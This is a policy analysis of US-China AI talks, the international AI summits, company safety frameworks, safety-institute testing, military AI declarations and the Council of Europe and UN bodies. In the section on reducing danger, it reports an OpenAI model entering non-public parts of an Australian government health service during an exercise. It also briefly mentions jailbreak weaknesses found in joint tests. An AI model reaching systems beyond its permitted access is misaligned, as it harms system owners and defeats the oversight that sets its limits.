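Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the agreement in two sentences, without giving a date or agenda for the talks (*Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) counted AI among the summit's welcome outcomes, though the form and substance of the talks were still unclear.

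The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the meeting "constructive". Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, quote a Washington analyst, Sourabh Gupta, who thought the word was deserved because the meeting had opened a channel of communication. But the two governments had different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the dialogue as a specialised channel for managing risk. Beijing saw it more as one pillar of the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, so simply holding the meeting achieved much of what it wanted.

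In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the two countries' most precise joint statement on AI, and both governments published it. It required very little of either, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. It also covers only the final decision. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, decision support and targeting recommendations among the military uses of AI. A president could order a nuclear strike because an AI system had misread radar data and still comply with the 2024 statement.

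The talks lapsed after the Geneva meeting, without a second session. In September 2026, Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

### The revival of 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to a new dialogue on AI, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed it within days, on 19 May, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the same statement.

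The next step came at trade talks in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The American side proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's report on the day, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained a single sentence on AI, at the end. Security officials and diplomats had led the American side in 2024, but now trade negotiators were handling the subject. They are more senior and closer to both presidents, which makes agreement easier, but their role also means that a trade dispute could easily interrupt the talks on AI.

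Xi then made a state visit to Washington. At the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). The summit closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026), but by 26 September both governments had published accounts with a short passage on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both passages.

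| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed "on the establishment of" it |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" | The same words |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |

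The passages are so similar that officials almost certainly agreed on the wording. They differ slightly on the date. An October meeting would have satisfied only the American version, while a November one would satisfy both. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count an earlier one, presumably the New York talks.

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but China's text continued to use "AI". This may not matter in practice, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the agreement didn't cover it because an ordinary model had caused it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House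 text also doesn't define an incident. The episode shows that when one government announces that both leaders agreed on something, the other government may not act as if they had.

In its account of the leaders' meeting, China said that AI must stay under human control. Its foreign ministry also reported that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found the one-page statement light on details. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, soon wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

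### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent raised expectations in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange. China's public summary did not mention testing.

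Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the US government may well regard that as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither government described the conversation as a session of the dialogue, and no public record of a separate session had appeared by early December. The fairest score is "unconfirmed", because officials could have met without announcing it, although the two governments did announce the Geneva meeting in 2024.

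There is also no sign yet that the incident channel is working. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or what the other side should do on receiving one. The channel needs all three to function, and it also needs each side to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though there was a telephone line between the two defence ministries at the time.

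### Three accounts of Shenzhen

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen produced three descriptions of what they had agreed about AI, and they don't match.

Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but that the leaders "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control and suppress the technology. Because the minimum is undefined and Trump opposes strong rules, the guardrails could amount to almost nothing.

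The next day, Bessent made a much more specific claim on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

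The broadest version of the promise would require a human to take part each time a drone picked a target, which would rule out autonomous weapons as the term is normally understood. The narrowest would allow a general to order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. The United States was opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week, so it more plausibly meant to accept the narrow version.

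The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not report that the two leaders agreed on this. Bessent may have been applying Xi's general remark to military decisions, or the leaders may have gone further in private than China chose to publish. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

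Set side by side, the statements on human control have become broader since 2024 while their public basis has become weaker.

| Date | What humans should control | Who has put it on record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing |
| September 2026 | AI in general | The Chinese government, in writing |
| 19 November 2026 | AI in general | The Chinese government, as Xi's remark |
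| 20 November 2026 | "Any military decisions", or only major operations | Bessent, on television |

After the Beijing summit, China confirmed Bessent's claim within days. Two weeks after Shenzhen, it had not published a similar confirmation of the military understanding. Until China does so, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American description of a private conversation.

### Indicators for private talks

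Most of the milestones for treaties are useless here, because nobody votes, signs or ratifies. Five other things are observable.

Matching texts from the two governments show that both are willing to be held to the same wording, though vague wording is easier to match. Naming officials lets outsiders know whom to hold responsible and which part of each government is in charge. A meeting held on the promised date shows that the talks can continue without a summit. A test of the channel, even a routine call between duty officers, shows that someone answers. A follow-up document, such as a definition of "incident" or a list of contacts, shows that officials kept working after the leaders' meeting.

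| Event | Matching texts | Officials named for the next step | Next meeting held as promised | Channel tested | Follow-up document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Only "constructive" | No | No second session | No channel agreed | None known |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Yes | No | None promised | No channel agreed | None known |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Yes, within days | No | Yes, in September, though no date was set | No channel agreed | Yes, the September texts |
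| Washington, September 2026 | Yes, except for the technology's name | Partly: Bessent and He led the preparation, but nobody is named for the channel | Unconfirmed | No sign of a test | None known |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Only on human control in general | No | Not yet due | No sign of a test | A general action plan promised |

The Beijing agreement scores best, which is surprising because it attracted little attention and promised only talks. It led to a meeting and then to a text. The Washington summit has the best wording but has so far fallen short on every indicator that requires action. Shenzhen scores worst, although it made the most dramatic headlines.

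The five columns should carry different weights. A tested channel would be an outcome, whereas matching texts and follow-up documents are outputs, so one routine test of a channel would be better evidence of progress than another summit statement.

Two of the open entries could change soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could include the missing rules for the channel. If the published plan omits them, the September agreement will start to look like the 2023 one, which led to a single meeting.

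### Can the talks reduce danger?

The main argument for the talks is that they could help keep an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. AI agents already break into systems that nobody told them to enter. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If an American model did the same to a Chinese military network, Chinese analysts would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. If Washington promptly told them that a test had gone wrong, they might not believe it, but they would have a reason to wait and a claim to check.

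Chinese specialists share this worry. A Tsinghua University expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She considers a broad cooperation framework unrealistic and recommends narrow projects instead, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and rehearsals for an AI incident. Lonergan compares the dialogue and the channel to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. On this view, the agreement does not need to be binding, because neither side wants an accidental war.

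A second argument is that both governments have reason to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals and terrorists. The Tsinghua expert mentions the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state groups, and in September Xi proposed working together to guard against the malicious use of AI. A group that used a model to design a pathogen would threaten both countries, whichever one had built the model.

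Sceptics can reply that all this is "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that can be made and broken without penalty. The agreements have no enforcement or verification, as Lonergan acknowledges, and their key terms are undefined. After the Beijing summit, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, had already argued that the two governments meant different things by "strategic stability", the phrase they now use to frame their whole relationship. Both governments had also warmly welcomed the earlier round of talks, which lapsed after one session with no visible penalty for either.

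The US-China channel is most credible for incidents that have already crossed a border and least credible for early warnings, which would be more valuable. Unverified statements can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. This is roughly the case after an accident that the other side is bound to notice, because the country responsible gains by explaining itself quickly. But when a laboratory discovers that its unreleased model can do something alarming, there is less reason to report it, since doing so would reveal how far ahead the laboratory is and silence would probably go undetected.

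Even for accidents, the United States and China need to agree beforehand on what warrants an alert. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that they still lack shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a late or badly worded alert could itself cause alarm. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could obstruct even that.

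The sceptics are right that the human-control statements have not visibly changed anything, but they are too quick to dismiss the channel. It could be useful even between governments that distrust each other completely, and it would cost very little to run. These are reasons to build it, but there is no evidence yet that anyone has done so.

### No limit on who can obtain what

The US and China have not yet agreed to anything that restricts the spread of AI capabilities. The nuclear statement and Bessent's military understanding concern how a state uses technology it already has. The dialogue is for exchanging views, and the channel would carry news of an incident after it had happened. Lonergan notes that these arrangements would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them. An American or Chinese company could publish the parameters of a dangerous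 model without breaching any of these arrangements, so there is no reason to expect that the talks have changed the download gap.

The exchange on testing methods is the only item that might eventually lead to a limit. If both governments used the same test of how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, they could later agree on a score above which developers should not make a model freely downloadable. Such an agreement is several steps away, because testing appears only on the American list of topics. Each government would also have to be willing to impose the limit on its own companies, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he is not.

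Bessent doesn't appear to expect protection from an agreement either. In the CNBC interview, he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The main restriction on what China can obtain is the American controls on chip exports, which Washington imposes alone and tightened three days before the leaders met.

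## AI summits and the promises made at them

The United States and China also meet at the AI summits, a series of large conferences that Britain started in November 2023. The summits have no permanent staff and no power to make law. The host government drafts a declaration, other governments decide whether to sign it, and companies announce pledges. Nobody ratifies these promises, so the best available check is whether the governments and companies kept them by the dates they gave.

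### From catastrophe to access

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. All 28 countries represented there, including China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), as did the European Union. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

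The Seoul summit followed in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers' text is the closest any summit has come to addressing proliferation. In it, they recognise that a model could pose a severe risk by meaningfully helping non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the discussions, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory.

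France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) concentrated on access, sustainability and the digital divide. It did little on severe risks beyond commending the two earlier summits and noting the voluntary commitments made there. Sixty-one countries signed, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned of "excessive regulation", DW (2025) reported. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

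India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, shifted the focus further towards development. In the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration, governments "take note" of initiatives six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The passage on security supports industry-led measures and further study, but it does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it sets no limit on any model. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted the absence of concrete commitments. The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed the declaration.

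| Summit and text | Endorsed by | Notable absences | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among those represented | Central subject |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | Shared with innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Specific dangerous capabilities, and a plan for thresholds |
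| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries | United States, Britain | Brief reference to earlier work |
| Delhi, 2026 | 86 countries and 2 organisations, later 91 in all | None of the leading AI powers | General remarks on security |

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

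### Did signatures rise because the content thinned?

The table and China's record both fit the common complaint that the declarations gained signatures as they lost content. China signed the general warning at Bletchley, did not sign the more specific ministerial statement in Seoul, and signed again in Paris and Delhi.

But the totals exaggerate the effect, because more countries attended the later summits. Only 28 countries attended Bletchley, so it could not have produced 91 signatures. Paris drew participants from more than 100 countries, so its 61 signatures were a smaller share of those present than at Bletchley. Domestic politics also mattered, so weak commitments did not guarantee a signature. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden but refused a much less demanding text in Paris three weeks after Trump took office.

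Whether the summits have become less substantial also depends on what a government wants from them. For a country with few data centres, affordable access to AI may be more pressing than a model that only an American company can build. That is a good reason to change the agenda, but the Delhi text promises little even on access. It takes note of a voluntary charter and commits nobody to providing computing power or money. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

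The complaint therefore describes the series accurately, but four summits are too few to show that weaker wording brought in the extra countries.

### Promises that someone can check

Bletchley's clearest success was a scientific report that governments promised and then delivered. The British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would lead a "State of the Science" report on the most capable models. An interim version was ready for Seoul and a full one for Paris, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) continued the series.

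In a second Bletchley promise, which was slower to take effect, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

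At the Paris summit, governments reaffirmed a plan for a UN dialogue on AI governance. The dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Paris summit deserves little credit for this, because UN members had already agreed to the dialogue in September 2024.

The Delhi promise that is easiest to check came from companies, which agreed to generate evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes this as one of two voluntary company commitments. The Geneva summit would be a good time to check whether the companies have published usable data. Even full compliance would not affect who can obtain a dangerous capability.

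### The Seoul promise by companies

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul, are the best test of what a summit promise can achieve, because they name the companies, a product and a deadline. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also specifies what the frameworks should contain:

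- thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, with an explanation of how it chose them;
- the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- the steps the company would take if a model reached a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all.

A note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. If companies followed all this, outsiders could predict what a company would do from its framework and a model's test results.

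By the end of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, though xAI's was still a draft. Four more companies had signed only days earlier, and MLex (2025) noted that they included more Chinese companies. Two of the four also had frameworks, and in March METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks in all.

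| Signatories | Published a severe-risk framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Three with a policy before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Twelve other original signatories outside China | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Two American companies that joined in 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | None |
| Three Chinese companies | None | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

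The total was still twelve in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the eight other companies, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Neither document fulfils the company's promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework almost 16 months after the deadline.

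None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Chinese companies have not necessarily rejected the idea, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that a separate set of Chinese industry commitments closely resembled the Seoul commitments, with promises to test for severe threats and to be open about models' capabilities and limits. But these are also only promises, and they don't replace a published framework that outsiders can read. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's most prominent developers, never signed the Seoul commitments.

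The missing frameworks matter more for proliferation than one would expect from a score of twelve out of twenty, because IBM, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have all released open-weight models. Nobody can recall such a model, so its developer has to judge the danger before release, which is when a threshold would be useful.

### What the published frameworks contain

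A company can publish a safety framework without committing itself to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, so a fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. The typical framework is weak by that standard too. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best practice found anywhere in the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median.

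The frameworks also fall short of what the companies promised in Seoul. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that they have broken a promise.

Most of the published frameworks name both biological and cyber misuse. In the versions current in 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Magic set thresholds or risk levels for both, while xAI and Nvidia listed both among the dangers they assess. Anthropic had formal thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but treated cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating. Naver addressed misuse in more general terms, and Cohere concentrated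 on risks to its business customers.

Companies have since weakened some of the strongest promises. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced some binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not commit to following alone. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023.

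The Seoul text allows revisions if companies explain them publicly, and there is a reasonable argument for making a pause conditional. If one careful company stops and its competitors continue, a less careful developer may release the same dangerous model slightly later. But the companies knew about competition when they signed, and they promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not control, with no exception for cases where a rival went ahead. An observer who counted only published frameworks would have missed that the most important promise in them was getting weaker.

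### The thresholds that governments planned

In Seoul, government ministers also said they planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The British press release described this in stronger terms, as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds.

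The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, and the Delhi declaration doesn't mention them. The 27 governments have not published a common set. The ministers had stated only an ambition, so they broke no agreement, but in practice they did not deliver the thresholds.

The obstacles are the same as for a US-China limit based on test scores, plus the problem of deciding which safeguards count. Ministers in Seoul were able to agree on what would be dangerous without saying who would stop it.

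Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules that refer to company frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Both let companies choose many of their own limits, so neither replaces the common thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul.

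### What the safety institutes have produced

A network of government AI safety institutes is responsible for shared tests. It began with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The network, which does not include China, held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

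The members have run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in 2024, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how they ran the tests could change the results. The second, published in June 2025, covered two open-weight models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules were a particular problem. The third, published the following month, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools.

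This work is useful because governments can't enforce a common limit if their institutes get different scores for the same model. The results are about methods, and they improve the measurement of danger. But they don't require any member to block a model, and they don't change who can download one.

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December 2025 their international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping "safety" fits the shift in the summits' subjects, although "measurement" also describes the members' joint work more accurately. A better indicator of progress than the name is whether the joint tests continue and begin to cover the capabilities that the Seoul ministers identified.

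### The military summits

The main summits leave out military AI. Governments discuss it at a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The number of endorsements at these summits has gone down.

| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
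| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

The Call to Action mostly invited further discussion. The Blueprint went further by calling for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and for preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. China declined to endorse the Blueprint, yet two months later Xi agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear decisions. China evidently could accept that provision while rejecting the document as a whole, so a country's refusal to endorse a text is poor evidence that it opposes any particular provision.

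The 2026 result was a clear setback because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, stayed out even though the text was still non-binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. About two weeks later, both countries endorsed the Delhi declaration, so they were evidently willing to sign an AI declaration as long as it did not commit their armed forces to anything.

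The United States published its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at The Hague in February 2023 with no other endorsers. A revised version had 31 endorsers by 1 November 2023 and 58 by late November 2024. China and Russia were not among them. The declaration calls for careful testing, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

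The revision removed a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. The number of endorsers rose afterwards, but that doesn't show that the deletion attracted them, because the first version was a proposal that the United States had not yet opened for endorsement. Because of the deletion, the 58 governments agreed to less than the original text contained. Neither version limits the sale or transfer of autonomous weapons, so a state could follow every recommendation and still export any number of them.

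### Would companies have acted anyway?

The timing of the company frameworks is the best evidence that a summit changed anyone's conduct. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the eight days up to and including the opening of the Paris summit. Six companies in different countries are unlikely to have finished their first frameworks so close together by chance, so the deadline almost certainly affected when they published, and it may be why some published at all.

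The objection that companies would have acted anyway is strongest for the market leaders. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before they signed the Seoul commitments, so crediting the commitments with those policies would mistake a selection effect for a causal one. But Google DeepMind published its policy only four days before the summit, and Britain had been pressing developers to publish safety policies since before Bletchley, so the prospect of a summit may have influenced companies before any of them signed.

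It is harder to judge what the other companies would have done without the Seoul promise. Microsoft and Amazon would probably have written some kind of framework eventually, because European rules were on the way and large customers increasingly wanted evidence of safety work. The promise achieved less where these pressures were weaker. Twelve of the 17 signatories from outside China published a framework, but none of the three from China did. Mistral is an exception, because it still had no public framework in June 2026 even though it is subject to European rules and had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code.

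There is much less evidence of changes beyond publication. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. At the time, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to paying for outside reviews of their compliance. Companies have held back or restricted some powerful models, but the clearest cases come from developers that had policies before Seoul.

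Earlier promises give a rough idea of what happens when companies don't have to deliver a single visible product. In 2023, American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model parameters from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score for protecting parameters was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security they preferred not to describe, so the scores don't prove neglect. But outsiders had almost nothing they could use to check this promise, which matters for proliferation because a stolen model can spread just as a published one does.

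## Civilian AI governance: the Council of Europe treaty, the UN bodies and country scorecards

Outsiders can follow official work on civilian AI fairly easily, though they struggle to check company promises. The Council of Europe publishes a list of the states that have signed and ratified its AI treaty. The UN records who attends its meetings and how they vote, and research groups score countries on how well they govern AI. Very few of these indicators provide any information about weapons, usually because the people who designed the treaty, body or index left out military uses on purpose.

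### A treaty that stops short of defence

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Nine countries and the EU signed that day, including the United States, Britain and Israel. By March 2026, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, 18 countries and the EU had signed, but none had ratified it.

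The treaty enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January, for example, the treaty would bind those five from 1 May. The EU can count toward the five but not toward the three, because it is not a member state of the Council. The Council's Treaty Office records each ratification online.

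Entry into force will be a weaker milestone than it sounds. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino all signed on the first day and could bring the treaty into force by themselves, but none of them is home to a company that builds leading AI models. Which large signatories ratify, and what they declare when they do, would be more informative.

Those declarations matter because the treaty treats governments and companies differently. Parties must apply its principles to their own public authorities and to private firms acting for them. The principles include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must have a way to challenge it. Governments must also assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. For other private companies,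 each party can choose between applying these obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Private companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so this choice affects how the treaty applies to most of the AI development that people worry about.

On the three scales of Abbott and colleagues, the convention would score high on obligation once in force, but low on precision and delegation. Its principles are general, and no court or inspector interprets them. The parties meet in a conference, report to it within two years of joining, and settle disputes by negotiation. They may "adopt or maintain" measures to carry out the treaty, so a state whose laws already meet the standard may have to change nothing, which makes the agreement shallow for that state.

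Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention, in line with the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which kept defence out of the organisation's work. A party also need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too.

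The Council of Europe treaty normally covers a police force that scans faces in a train station. It covers an intelligence agency that uses a model to break into foreign networks only if the agency's government chooses not to use the national security exemption. It does not cover an army that buys attack drones or a state that sells them.

A public chatbot that helps someone grow a pathogen is a harder case, because a threat to life is also a threat to human rights, and a party could cite the treaty as a reason to restrict the model. But the treaty doesn't define a dangerous level of capability and has no rule on publishing a model's parameters. Even if more countries ratified it, one party could allow the model's release while another banned it, and both would be complying.

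### How military AI dropped out of the UN's plans

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, then spent a year negotiating the details. The military exclusion grew wider over successive drafts.

The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) applied the exclusion to the resolution, which would not "touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The scientists might have argued that they could still study a military question as long as the resolution itself did not address it. The July 2025 draft ruled out that argument by also limiting "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain. The General Assembly kept this wider exclusion when it adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025. The sentence is in the preamble, where drafters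 usually put background, but the Panel has treated it as a firm limit on what it may study.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the Panel's size at 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or employer. They write one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not recommend policies, and may also write shorter briefs. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its two co-chairs summarize the discussion in writing.

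Of the steps of an agreement, this mandate covers only discussion, with one exception. In 2027, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". Those understandings would only feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 technology commitments that created both bodies. The Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

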